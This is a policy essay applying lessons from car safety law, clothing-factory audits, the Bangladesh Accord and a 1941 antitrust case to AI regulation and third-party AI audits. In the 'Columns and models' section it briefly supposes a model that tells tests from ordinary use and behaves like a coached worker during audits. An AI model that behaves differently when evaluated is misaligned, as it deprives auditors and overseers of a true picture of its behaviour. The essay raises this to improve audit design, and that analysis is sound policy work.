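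In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court ruled for MacPherson. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that a maker owes reasonable care to people other than the first buyer if it knows they will use the product and the product is likely to endanger people when carelessly made. Other states followed. In the 1960s courts went further and held makers liable for injuries from defective products even when the makers had been careful.

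Lawsuits then began to influence how engineers designed cars. *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968) concerned a head-on collision that drove the steering column of a Corvair into the driver's head. General Motors argued that crashing was not an intended use of its cars. A federal appeals court ruled that crashes are foreseeable, so a maker must take reasonable care to limit the injuries they cause. Lawsuits also uncover facts that regulators miss. The ignition switch defect came to light largely because a Georgia family sued over their daughter's death. Their expert took two switches apart and found that General Motors had changed the design without changing the part number.

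Meeting a federal standard doesn't protect a maker from all such suits. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a passenger had died in a rear seat that had only a lap belt, which the standard allowed. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that her family could still argue that Mazda should have fitted a shoulder belt. Eleven years earlier, it had blocked a suit over a missing airbag because the government had deliberately given makers a choice of devices. States can't set a different design standard where a federal one exists, but their courts can usually still hear injury suits. Congress could divide authority this way in a federal AI law, though companies that want a single national set of rules would still face jury trials.

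Several families have sued AI companies, alleging that chatbots encouraged their children's suicides. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let one such case against Character.AI proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and the company later agreed to settle. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan says several judges have now found such suits viable at the first stage. In the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*, the law professor Zephyr Teachout objects to AI companies' defense that they didn't intend the harm. Car law supports her, since Buick was liable for the broken wheel even though it didn't intend the wheel to break.

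*A Well Traveled Path Forward for AI Products*, a newsletter essay, applies car law to AI agents. It says courts should ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether a reasonable design or warning would have reduced it, and whether the company's failure contributed to it. The last will often be hard to prove, because it is difficult to show what a teenager would have done without a chatbot, whereas an engineer can examine a broken switch. Liability is also weakest against the largest risks, because a company that caused a pandemic couldn't pay for the damage.

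### How many lives?

The usual measure of road safety is deaths per 100 million miles driven. FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), a table from the Federal Highway Administration, gives 50,894 deaths in 1966, or 5.50 per 100 million miles. In 2024, the latest year with an official count, there were 39,254 deaths, or 1.19 per 100 million. Americans drove 3,294,031 million miles that year. At the 1966 rate, the number of deaths would have been:

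5.50 × 3,294,031 ÷ 100 ≈ 181,000

That is about 142,000 more than actually died. The rate is still falling, and NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts it at 1.10.

Only part of this improvement is due to car design. According to NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, technologies associated with its standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. At the 1966 death rate, about 143,000 more people would have died in 2019 than did, so vehicle technology explains roughly 28% of the improvement. Better roads, drink-driving laws and emergency medicine must account for much of the rest.

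Carmakers would have installed some of the equipment without a rule. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) separates voluntary changes from those the standards required, and attributes 63% of the net benefits to the standards. The equipment cost about $1 trillion over the 52 years, including the extra fuel to carry it. The benefits were worth $17.3 trillion including the value people place on staying alive and healthy, or $3.7 trillion counting only items such as medical bills and lost work. Both figures are well above the cost, but the agency that wrote the standards also made these estimates.

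Other estimates differ widely. *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) summarises an earlier NHTSA study, which found 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them by seat belts. Those savings depended on people wearing their belts, which most Americans did not do until states began to require it in the 1980s. According to the journalist Christopher Jensen, the injury researcher Leon Robertson credited federal and state policies of all kinds with preventing about 5.8 million deaths from 1968 to 2015. This seems too high. The federal table implies about 3.6 million extra deaths if the 1966 rate had continued throughout those years, so a figure of 5.8 million assumes that driving would have become much more dangerous without those policies.

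The death rate fell by about 2.6% a year both in the two decades before the Act (1946 to 1966) and from 1966 to 2024. Sceptics can cite this as evidence that the law made no difference. But most of the earlier fall came soon after the war, and from 1961 to 1966 the rate rose from 4.92 to 5.50. The earlier pace was also probably hard to keep up for another 58 years, since the easiest gains had already been made.

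### Peltzman's drivers

The economist Sam Peltzman is the best-known sceptic of the standards. In 1975 he built a statistical model of road deaths from 1947 to 1965 and used it to predict how many people would have died from 1966 to 1972 without the new standards. The prediction was close to the actual number of deaths. He concluded that people drove safer cars faster and less carefully, which cancelled out the benefit, and he found signs that some of the risk had shifted to pedestrians.

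Economists now call this the Peltzman effect, and later studies suggest that it is real but usually smaller than he thought. Robert Crandall and John Graham found in 1984 that the standards had saved many occupants' lives, with only a partial offset. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied seat belt laws in 2003 and found no significant increase in deaths among people outside the car. But Clifford Winston and colleagues found in 2006 that drivers in Washington State responded to airbags and antilock brakes by driving more aggressively. Peltzman's data ended when many cars on the road still predated the standards and few people wore seat belts.

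Drivers can respond only to a change they notice, which may explain some of the disagreement. They can feel antilock brakes working, but hardly anyone drives faster because of a stronger door latch. Similarly, a company that trusts a well-tested AI agent may give it access to payroll and email and stop checking its work.

American car law still mainly protects the people inside the car. Pedestrian deaths rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,500 in 2022, while cars got bigger and did better in crash tests. An AI rating that measured only users' safety would have the same gap, since the victim of a cyberattack carried out with a model is usually someone who never used it.

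### The man with the red flag

Opponents of early AI rules point to Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 mph in the country and 2 mph in towns. It also required a person to walk at least 60 yards in front with a red flag. The investor Marc Andreessen has compared resistance to AI with this law.

Crooked Timber's *The red flag (not that one)* (2026) replies that he has the history wrong. Parliament meant the flag for steam traction engines, which frightened horses, and dropped it in 1878, before Karl Benz built his first petrol car. When Parliament repealed the rest of the law in 1896, England had at most a few dozen cars. Britain then abolished its speed limit for cars in 1931. By 1934 cars were killing more than 7,000 people a year, about 70% of them pedestrians and cyclists. Parliament brought in a 30 mph limit for built-up areas in 1935, the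 police enforced it, and deaths fell by more than 10% in the first year.

The reply covers the 1930s well but understates how much Victorian law held back cars. After 1878 the flag was no longer required, but someone still had to walk ahead of the vehicle, and the 4 mph limit stayed. The small number of cars in 1896 proves little, because a law that makes cars useless also keeps them rare. By then France and Germany had a head start. Still, Britain lost at most about ten years and had a large car industry within a generation.

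The more useful warning is that Parliament wrote a rule for one machine and it ended up governing another. NHTSA has a similar problem today. It explained in a speech on self-driving cars that its old standards assume a human driver, so a braking test may require a certain force on a foot pedal. A car without pedals needs an exemption, however well it stops. Compute thresholds for AI could become outdated in the same way.

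The argument about delay also applies to self-driving cars. The Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* argues that many people died because Congress failed to pass two bills to speed up the cars' introduction, and that AI policy risks the same mistake. This assumes that the early systems would have been as safe as the best ones now. Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) argues that car safety law is too lax, since about 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year and almost none die on airlines. It proposes that self-driving systems be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and never less safe in any of the conditions they are approved for. Waymo, the largest operator, claims to be eight to 12 times safer already, so the rule might not delay it much.

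### Counting AI accidents

NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes that involve self-driving systems or advanced driver assistance. The agency introduced this rule, the Standing General Order, in 2021 and kept it when loosening other rules for these vehicles, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the state's governor, recommends a reporting system for harm from AI and uses NHTSA's collection of defect reports as one model.

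The reports are useful as warnings but poor for comparing companies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that some reports are incomplete or unverified, that several may describe the same crash, and that a company whose cars drive more miles will have more crashes to report. Suppose a fleet has 10 crashes in a million miles one year and 30 crashes in six million miles the next. Its crash rate has halved, from 10 per million miles to 5, even though the number of crashes has tripled.

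California can calculate such rates because companies that test self-driving cars there must report their annual mileage and every collision. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) used these figures and found that the number of incidents was probably explained by more driving rather than greater danger. The study found no equivalent of mileage for other kinds of AI. A law on incident reports could require companies to report one, such as the number of hours agents spend working with access to outside systems. Companies would dislike publishing this figure because it would show competitors how fast their business was growing.

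With good reports, a regulator could also learn faster than NHTSA does now. *The Road to Optimal Safety* (Fodouop, 2023) proposes that NHTSA use self-driving car companies' data and simulation tools to revise its standards after each crash. An AI regulator could similarly use agents' logs to replay an incident with other developers' models and see whether they would have made the same mistake.

### Recalling a model

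A recall is in some ways easier for AI than for cars. Carmakers often fail to reach a quarter or more of owners, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from everyone at once. Software updates have begun to reduce this difference. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings to its Autopilot system, and most owners got the repair over the internet. A few months later, after more crashes, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair worked.

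The steps before a recall may be more worth copying than the recall itself. NHTSA has to show a pattern of failures and explain why it amounts to a defect, and the manufacturer can respond. There was no such procedure when the US government forced Anthropic's newest models offline in June 2026.

Frequent changes to AI models are harder to handle. Most cars keep the same design for years after they leave the factory, so an engineer can study one wreck and draw conclusions about thousands of identical cars. AI developers update their models often, and customers add their own instructions and tools, so an approval or safety rating could be out of date within weeks. European regulators have faced a mild version of this problem with cars. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) lists a United Nations regulation on software updates among the EU's requirements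 for automated vehicles, with similar duties in China and Japan but no federal one in the United States. The regulation requires a manufacturer to check whether an update affects anything the authority approved, and to go back to the authority if it does. An AI agency could ask the same question about each new version of a model.

The American system also depends on frequent small accidents. About 107 people a day died on the country's roads in 2024, usually one or two at a time, and each crash left evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a new self-driving system is at least as safe as the 2025 average, a company would need about 273 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.10 per 100 million miles). All American traffic covers that distance in about 45 minutes, so a trend in ordinary cars shows up quickly. Harm from chatbots to individual users is somewhat similar, and complaints,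 ratings, recalls and lawsuits suit it fairly well. Biological weapons don't produce a series of minor cases for investigators to study, so there would be enough evidence for a recall only after the serious harm had happened.

For those risks, the European system of requiring approval before sale makes more sense, although even type approval would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing.

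## Clothing factories: private audits and the Bangladesh Accord

A carmaker answers to a government agency that can test its cars and fine it. In the 1990s, clothing brands bought from factories owned by other companies, mostly in poorer countries with few labour inspectors, and no comparable agency checked those factories. When journalists reported on conditions inside, the brands wrote their own rules and paid private firms to check that suppliers followed them. AI companies now promise to hire outside auditors too, and they can learn what can go wrong from the clothing industry's roughly 30 years of experience.

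### Codes of conduct and short visits

From the 1980s, clothing companies in rich countries moved much of their sewing to suppliers abroad, whom they chose mainly on price. By the mid-1990s, reporters and campaigners had traced famous brands' clothes to factories that employed children, withheld overtime pay or locked workers in. Nike became the best-known target. The brands usually had no legal duty to these workers, but customers held them responsible.

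Brands responded with codes of conduct, which set standards that suppliers must meet on matters such as child labour, working hours, pay and safety. At first each company wrote its own code, but shared schemes followed. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of unions and labour groups, lists the main ones in its 2019 briefing *Fig Leaf for Fashion*. They include the SA8000 standard, which dates from 1997, and the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), which began in 2003 and covered more than 62,000 factories in various industries by 2019.

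The trade calls an inspection under one of these codes a social audit. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022), which draws on interviews with 20 auditors and 23 people from suppliers and brands, explains how one usually goes:

1. The brand chooses a code, and either the brand or the factory hires an auditing firm.
2. The firm sends one or more people for anything from half a day to a few days. The factory often knows the date.
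3. The auditors walk round, check pay and time records, and interview some of the workers, usually on site.
4. They send a list of violations and suggested corrections to whoever paid.
5. The factory and the brand decide what to do about it. If the scheme offers a certificate, it lasts between six months and three years.

The reports are confidential, so the workers and their unions generally can't read them.

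Auditors told Human Rights Watch that they rarely had enough time. One had worked on an investigation of an Asian manufacturer that took 100 days of staff time, included interviews away from the factory, and found several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. Brands pay for that kind of work only when they face a scandal. For routine audits, a firm that asks for three days is likely to lose the job to one that asks for half a day. Some factories also hire consultants who coach workers before the visit and help produce false records.

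Audits are especially bad at finding abuse that leaves no paperwork. When Elevate, a large auditing firm, surveyed workers in India, 28% reported sexual harassment, but only 0.8% of its Indian audits recorded any "inhumane treatment", the category that includes harassment. The gap looks even worse because the first figure is a share of workers and the second is a share of audits. If more than a quarter of workers have been harassed, nearly every factory with a few dozen employees must have had a case. Elevate acknowledged in 2019 that social audits are not designed to detect forced labour or harassment.

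### Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza

In September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed at least 250 people, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows. Three weeks earlier the factory had received an SA8000 certificate after an inspection overseen by RINA, an Italian firm. SA8000 covers fire safety, but the auditors had either overlooked this kind of danger or never seen it.

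Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka in Bangladesh, housed several clothing factories with about 5,000 workers. On 23 April 2013 cracks appeared in its walls, and everyone left. An engineer inspected the cracks and said the building was unsafe. The shops and the bank on the lower floors stayed shut the next day, but the factory owners ordered their workers back in. The building collapsed on them, killing more than 1,100 people.

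At least two of the factories had undergone social audits. According to Clean Clothes Campaign, TÜV Rheinland inspected one under the BSCI scheme and said the building was of "good construction quality". Bureau Veritas inspected another and overlooked several obvious building violations.

Auditors are usually defended on the grounds that a social audit doesn't assess a building's structure and that they aren't structural engineers, both of which are true. One of the largest auditing companies used a safety checklist with seven items on emergencies, five on fire, eight on toilets and eight on the work floor, and no section on structural safety. But auditors without engineering expertise shouldn't praise a building's construction. The buyers had ordered an audit of working conditions in a country with a history of collapsing buildings, and could have asked an engineer to inspect the columns.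 The audits also didn't cover the brands' own conduct, such as the low prices and short deadlines that gave owners a reason to keep the machines running.

### Does it matter who pays?

The company with the 28-item checklist gave its records to Short, Toffel and Hugill on condition that they didn't name it. Their paper, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), analysed 16,795 audits carried out between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Clothing was one of the most common industries, along with accessories, electronics and toys. They counted the violations in each report and compared each factory with itself over time, so that differences in size, industry or country wouldn't distort the result.

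When the factory or its agent paid for the audit, the auditors reported 8% fewer violations than when the brand paid, or about 5.9 instead of 6.5. Audit teams of men and women reported 7% more violations than all-male teams. Teams that included someone who had inspected the factory before reported 4% fewer, perhaps because a returning auditor looks for the same problems as last time or has become friendly with the managers. Training in audit skills raised the number of violations reported.

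The 8% difference probably understates the problem, because the study counts only the violations auditors recorded, and nobody checked how many they had missed. If brand-paid auditors also overlooked or left out many violations, the comparison wouldn't show it. The same limitation affects the study's most encouraging figure, a drop of 2.8 violations between a factory's first audit and its fourth. Some factories had surely made repairs, but others may have learned to hide violations.

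Audits can still do some good. *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) identifies several conditions under which codes and monitoring are more likely to accompany better labour standards.

### The Gujarat experiment

Finding out how often auditors lie requires independently checking what they audited. Economists did this for pollution in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting plants have had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom the plant chooses and pays. The rules look strict, since the regulator certifies audit teams and re-examines them every two years, a firm can audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files false reports can lose its certificate.

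In practice a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something else. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have audits and randomly put about half of them (233, according to 3ie, which helped to fund the research) under new rules:

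- The regulator's scheme assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant couldn't refuse.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency went back without warning and repeated a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the agency.

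The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Towards the end, the agency also made surprise visits to a sample of these plants and found that 29% of the ordinary audits had falsely reported a plant as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as within the limit, which brings the share down to about 6%.

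Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new rules, when the plant was no longer their customer. So the reason the ordinary system was failing was not that it had attracted dishonest firms.

Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the drop coming from the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most reason to clean up, and honest audits would have changed less if nobody had acted on them.

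Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed, and they warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Measuring pollution is also easier than finding out whether a supervisor harasses his staff. But unlike the factory audit data, their study includes independent measurements to check the auditors' reports against. It also suggests that certifying and rotating auditors achieves little if the inspected company still picks them.

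### The Accord

Within weeks of the Rana Plaza collapse, brands began to sign the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It was a five-year contract between the brands, two international union federations and eight of their Bangladeshi member unions, and more than 200 brands eventually joined. It differed from a code of conduct in almost every respect:

- **Inspectors.** Qualified engineers who worked for the Accord, rather than for a brand or a factory, examined each building's structure, wiring and fire safety.
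- **Publication.** The Accord published the findings for each factory, with a timetable for repairs.
- **Money.** Brands paid for the inspections in proportion to how much they bought, up to $500,000 a year each. They also promised to make sure that suppliers could afford the repairs.
- **Sanctions.** If a factory refused to make repairs, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it.
- **Arbitration.** If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration and ask a court to enforce the result.

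Unions used the arbitration clause twice. Iqbal (2026), in *The Governance of Global Supply Chains*, recounts that the brands raised procedural objections, which failed, and then settled. One agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million. No brand had faced anything like this for breaking its own code of conduct, because it had not made that promise to anyone else.

(An agreement among competitors to stop buying from someone can break competition law, as a guild of American dress designers discovered in 1941. The Accord's boycott had a safety purpose and the unions' agreement.)

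Several large North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, didn't want to give unions that power. They set up the rival Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which also ran inspections and training for five years. No union signed it, and Iqbal says it relied on the brands' voluntary participation.

By the end of 2018, the Accord and the Alliance each reported that their factories had fixed about nine-tenths of the hazards inspectors had found. This is evidence against the view that the Accord worked only because it was binding. But the two schemes used a common building standard and many factories supplied brands in both, so the Alliance may have owed some of its success to the Accord. The binding Accord also outlasted the Alliance, which closed in December 2018. The Accord continued until June 2020, then handed its local work to a permanent council in which factory owners, brands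 and unions have equal representation.

The Accord's engineers found dangers that social auditors kept missing. In 2017 a boiler exploded at the Multifabs factory in Bangladesh. According to Clean Clothes Campaign, a BSCI audit by TÜV Rheinland had failed to highlight many safety defects there that the Accord had already published. But the Accord's inspections hadn't covered boilers either, because it was written in response to recent fires and building collapses.

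### What owners and organisers say

Around the end of 2022, Iqbal interviewed 13 people in Bangladesh. Seven were from companies in the industry with 250 to 60,000 workers, and six were union leaders, activists or charity staff. The industry group mostly praised the Accord and the Alliance, and said larger factories had become much safer. Both groups said small factories had not caught up.

The Accord set up a fund for repairs in 2017, but most of the factory owners Iqbal interviewed had received nothing from the brands. They had paid for fire doors and stronger columns themselves, and said that prices had then fallen. One complained that small factories that ignored the rules could undercut him. Another said a supplier who rejects a brand's terms loses the order because the brand has "ten other options".

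Subcontracting made this worse. A big factory that is late with an order may pass some of the work to a smaller one that no brand has inspected. One activist told Iqbal about owners who keep one good factory to show to buyers and make some of the clothes in others. Another said that safety committees are active only when a buyer visits.

The Accord did least for unions, although unions had signed it. Under pressure from the Accord and buyers, many factories let their workers form unions, but the same activist described owners who bribed a labour leader, registered a union on paper and kept the documents themselves. An auditor who asked whether such a factory had a union would record that it did.

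Meanwhile, ordinary audits have multiplied. Another of the activists said that a factory may now face audits on ten to twelve days a month, which take up 60% to 70% of the time of the staff responsible for safety.

Thirteen interviews can't establish how many buildings are safer, and each group had its own interests, since owners want higher prices and organisers want stronger unions. Their accounts are most convincing where they agree, as they do about the small factories.

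### AI's data workers

Fashion comes up far less often than nuclear technology in arguments about AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on the nuclear analogy, which politicians and heads of AI companies also use regularly. The clothing comparison comes mostly from a few researchers who study working conditions.

Some writers apply the clothing-factory analogy to data workers, the people who label images, rate a model's answers and filter out disturbing material so that developers can train AI systems. Many work for outsourcing companies in Kenya, India or the Philippines. In Verdict's interview *Workers powering the AI industry face terrible conditions*, Mark Graham of Oxford University compares AI companies with the clothing brands that failed to foresee the sweatshop reports of the late 1990s. He thinks the brands would have spent less by fixing the problem at the start than they did on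 years of public relations and checks.

Graham founded Fairwork, a project that scores employers on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. In April and May 2023 its researchers visited three centres in Kenya and Uganda belonging to Sama, a data-labelling company that advertises itself as ethical. In *The poverty of ethical AI*, Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) reported low wages, insecure work, tight discipline and sexual harassment. Fairwork found that Sama met none of the project's principles. After the company made changes, its score rose to five out of ten, but by the 2024–25 assessment it had fallen to three.

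Muldoon and colleagues blame the market more than the managers. A client can move a labelling contract to the other side of the world for a small saving, so a company that pays its workers more risks losing the work. A Bangladeshi factory owner with ten competitors faces the same pressure. When content moderators in Kenya organised for better conditions, Meta moved the work to Ghana, according to *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026), a report by the Aapti Institute, an Indian research group, for the German development agency GIZ.

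The institute makes the most detailed comparison with clothing. In both industries a rich company hires a supplier, which may hire another, and each can say that someone else employs the worker. After Rana Plaza the clothing industry got the Accord. The institute argues that AI has no equivalent because developers don't have to name their suppliers, let independent inspectors verify conditions, or make promises that anyone can enforce. Fairwork offers a certificate, but companies can ignore it.

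The comparison with clothing suppliers is good, but the Accord would suit data work less well than the comparison suggests. The Accord dealt with columns, wiring and fire exits, which an engineer can inspect. Data workers complain mainly of low pay, trauma, harassment and hostility to unions, which the clothing industry's audits and the Accord handled worst. Data work has also had no single disaster like the Rana Plaza collapse to put it on the front page, though someone who spends a year looking at violent images may be badly harmed.

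Data work leaves better records than sewing, though, because outsourcing companies log each worker's speed, accuracy and screen time. GIZ's report describes a project in which the African Content Moderators Union and a data rights group use privacy law to obtain these logs and work out what conditions were like. The institute points out that the right to demand such records exists mainly where European privacy law applies. It also worries that inspectors need a physical workplace to visit. That is a problem when people label data at home, but Fairwork's researchers were able to walk round Sama's centres.

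Some laws that cover clothing companies already apply to AI companies too. France, Germany and Norway require large companies to look for abuses in their supply chains. The European Union adopted a similar directive in 2024 but has since narrowed and delayed it. Fairwork's *Building Fair AI Supply Chains* advertises certification partly as a way to prepare for that directive. Human Rights Watch would object if companies used a certificate as proof of compliance. It wants lawmakers to ensure that passing an audit never protects a company from penalties or lawsuits.

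### State laws and Scholl's objection

The same evidence is relevant to a different kind of audit, in which outsiders check whether a frontier model is dangerous. Illinois lawmakers have passed a bill, SB 315, that provides for third-party audits of frontier developers. California's registry of AI auditors would give that state some influence over who may conduct audits.

In one influential version of the idea, the government sets safety standards in terms of results and licenses private verification organisations. Developers can choose to hire one of these organisations and, if they pass, get some protection from lawsuits. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, argues that this would separate technical judgements from politics. Gillian Hadfield, an academic, and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed something similar.

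The policy researcher Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, thinks the verifiers would compete to be quick and cheap. He argues from finance and doesn't mention clothing. Before the crash of 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade packages of loans. If one agency hesitated to give the top grade, the bank could go to another. The government had certified these agencies too. Penalties for bad work came years later and were small. He notes that an accounting firm that had worked for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid only $745,000.

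The clothing industry's record supports Scholl on most of this. Auditors competed on price and reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit. Clean Clothes Campaign says that the auditing firms behind the worst failures suffered no lasting harm. It suggests adding a clause to auditors' contracts that lets injured workers sue if the audit missed a danger it should have found. AI laws could copy this remedy. The proposal Scholl criticises would instead make it harder for injured people to sue a developer that had passed an audit.

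Scholl's argument against random assignment is less convincing. He says it would destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. In Gujarat, however, competition had mostly produced cheaper reports, and auditors became more accurate once they stopped competing for clients and their pay depended on accuracy. Under random assignment, verifiers could still compete to get into the pool.

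A registry can keep out unqualified auditors in California, but it may not ensure honest audits. Gujarat's auditors were on an official list and had to have the right degrees, yet they still misreported 29% of the time. Whether Illinois and California get honest audits will depend more on who chooses the auditor, who pays, and whether anybody repeats the tests.

### Columns and models

An engineer could tell within hours that Rana Plaza was unsafe. The Accord's inspectors had a building code, known strengths for concrete and steel, and a century of experience with fires. Once the brands paid competent people to inspect the factories, the main difficulties were money and willpower. AI auditors, by contrast, have no agreed standard for how much testing is enough or which results should stop a release. With better incentives they would report their findings more honestly, but they still wouldn't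 know what to look for.

This also makes it harder to copy the surprise checks from Gujarat, which worked because two people using the same instrument should get the same reading. A second team could repeat an AI auditor's tests, but both might miss the same danger. An agency could instead build a known flaw into a practice model and see which auditors find it. That would measure their skill, at least at finding the kinds of flaws people already know about.

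Some parts of an AI audit are as straightforward as checking a factory's fire exits. An inspector can establish who has access to a model's weights, whether a test environment is connected to the internet, and whether staff reported an incident. A model's hidden tendencies, like harassment in a factory, are harder to detect. A short visit may not reveal them, and a model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use may behave like a coached worker. A developer could also do the equivalent of keeping a factory for show, by letting auditors examine the model it plans to sell while its staff work with a stronger one that nobody outside has seen.

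Frontier AI developers also face less pressure from their buyers than clothing factories do. A clothing brand can drop a factory and find another, and the Accord used that power as a sanction. A frontier developer has millions of customers, and few of them could insist on fixes, though a large bank or a government department might. Auditors are in a weak position too, because there are only about five frontier developers and a firm that offends one of them could lose a fifth of its market. Paying auditors from a common fund would help, and so would letting a public body assign them.

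Enforcement needs someone with a reason to complain about violations. The Bangladesh Accord gave that role to unions, whose members would be inside if a factory collapsed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no such party, since only the companies and the president signed it. The people who would suffer from a cyberattack or an engineered disease don't belong to any organisation that could sign a contract on their behalf, so a government agency or a court would probably have to enforce the agreement.

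## The Fashion Originators' Guild: when industry rules break competition law

The brands in the Bangladesh Accord were competitors that agreed on a boycott, and agreements like that can be illegal even when they serve a good purpose. In the 1930s American dressmakers agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, and in 1941 the Supreme Court ruled that they had broken competition (antitrust) law. The same law applies to AI companies that want to slow down together.

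### Red cards and white cards

American law did almost nothing to stop one dressmaker from copying another, and copies usually sold for less than the originals. In 1932 a group of manufacturers founded the Fashion Originators' Guild of America to stop the copying. They objected only to the copying of American designs. *The Piracy Paradox* (Raustiala and Sprigman, 2006) points out that the manufacturers apparently thought it was fine to copy from Paris.

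The U.S. Supreme Court (1941) described how the Guild worked:

1. Members registered their designs with a Guild bureau.
2. Shops signed agreements not to sell copies. About 12,000 did so, more than half of them only because the Guild threatened to cut off their supplies.
3. The Guild paid "shoppers" to look for copies in stores, including stores that had not signed.
4. Guild tribunals decided whether a dress was a copy, and there were further tribunals for appeals.
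5. The Guild wrote the names of uncooperative shops on red cards and cooperative ones on white cards, and sent both sets to the manufacturers. Members could not sell to a shop on a red card.
6. The Guild audited its members' books and fined those who broke the rules. It fined one member $1,500 and warned that the next offence would cost $5,000.

The boycott was effective because shops needed the members' dresses. In 1936 the Guild's 176 manufacturers sold more than 60% of women's garments with a wholesale price of $10.75 or more (about $145 in 2005 money). Some textile companies joined in by refusing to sell cloth to dressmakers who supplied shops that didn't cooperate.

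The Guild also made rules that had nothing to do with copying. It limited the discounts members could give and barred them from taking part in shops' advertising or supplying people who sold dresses from homes or hotels. Once the members had a way to punish disobedience, they used it to reduce competition more generally.

### The ruling of 1941

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the Guild to stop, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order. Justice Hugo Black found that the scheme conflicted with two laws. The Clayton Act forbids sellers from supplying goods on the condition that the buyer won't deal in a competitor's goods, if this may substantially lessen competition. The Guild imposed that condition on every shop. The Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". The Guild argued that it had not fixed prices, limited production or lowered quality, but Black answered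 that other restraints could also be illegal. The members had enough power to drive out manufacturers who ignored their rules, and it didn't matter that they had not yet achieved a complete monopoly.

Black also objected that the Guild acted as a kind of private government. It wrote rules for an industry, tried offenders in its own tribunals and punished them without authority from Congress.

The Guild mainly defended its practices as "reasonable and necessary" to protect manufacturers, workers, shops and customers from piracy. The FTC had refused to hear much of the evidence for this, and Black agreed with the refusal. The members' purpose was to destroy a rival way of doing business that was legal, since the designs had neither patents nor copyright. He added that the boycott would have been unlawful even if every state had treated copying as a civil wrong. The Court therefore never decided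 how much harm copying did, and an industry could break the law by acting together against a danger even if the danger was real.

### Copying after the Guild

Manufacturers and shops have copied designs freely since 1941. Copyright covers a designer's sketch but usually not the dress made from it, because the law treats clothes as useful articles and protects only decoration that can be separated from their function. Trademarks protect a brand's name and logo but rarely the cut of a garment.

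The industry grew anyway. Raustiala and Sprigman put American clothing revenue at more than $173 billion in 2004, compared with about $56 billion for films and $12 billion for recorded music, both of which have strong copyright protection. They argue that copying may even help designers, which they call the piracy paradox, for two reasons. Copies make a style common, so people who want to stand out buy something new ("induced obsolescence"). Copying also leads designers to settle on a few themes each season, so customers can tell what is in fashion ("anchoring").

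The revenue figures are weak evidence because they include plain socks and T-shirts that nobody buys for the design. The comparison with Europe is more useful. European law gives designers more protection, but Raustiala and Sprigman found that companies there behave in much the same way.

The law professors Scott Hemphill and Jeannie Suk replied in 2009 that following a trend is different from copying a particular dress. People want to join a trend but also to look different, so many designers can profit from their own versions. A near-identical copy adds no variety and takes sales from the original. They thought close copying did the most harm to young designers, who have no famous trademark to protect them, and proposed a narrow right against it. Congress considered several bills on fashion design but passed none.

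Both views can be right, because an industry can flourish while some of its newcomers go out of business. But the Guild had predicted "devastating evils" for everyone from the manufacturer to the customer, which did not happen. This is a good reason for judges to be wary when competitors say they need to restrain competition. It is little help in judging whether AI companies are exaggerating the danger they pose, and a mistake about that could do far more harm than the loss of a few dress labels.

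### Two tests for an agreement

Taken literally, the Sherman Act would ban many ordinary contracts, so courts apply one of two tests. Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal per se. Courts condemn them without considering the reasons behind them, because experience has shown that they nearly always harm competition. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

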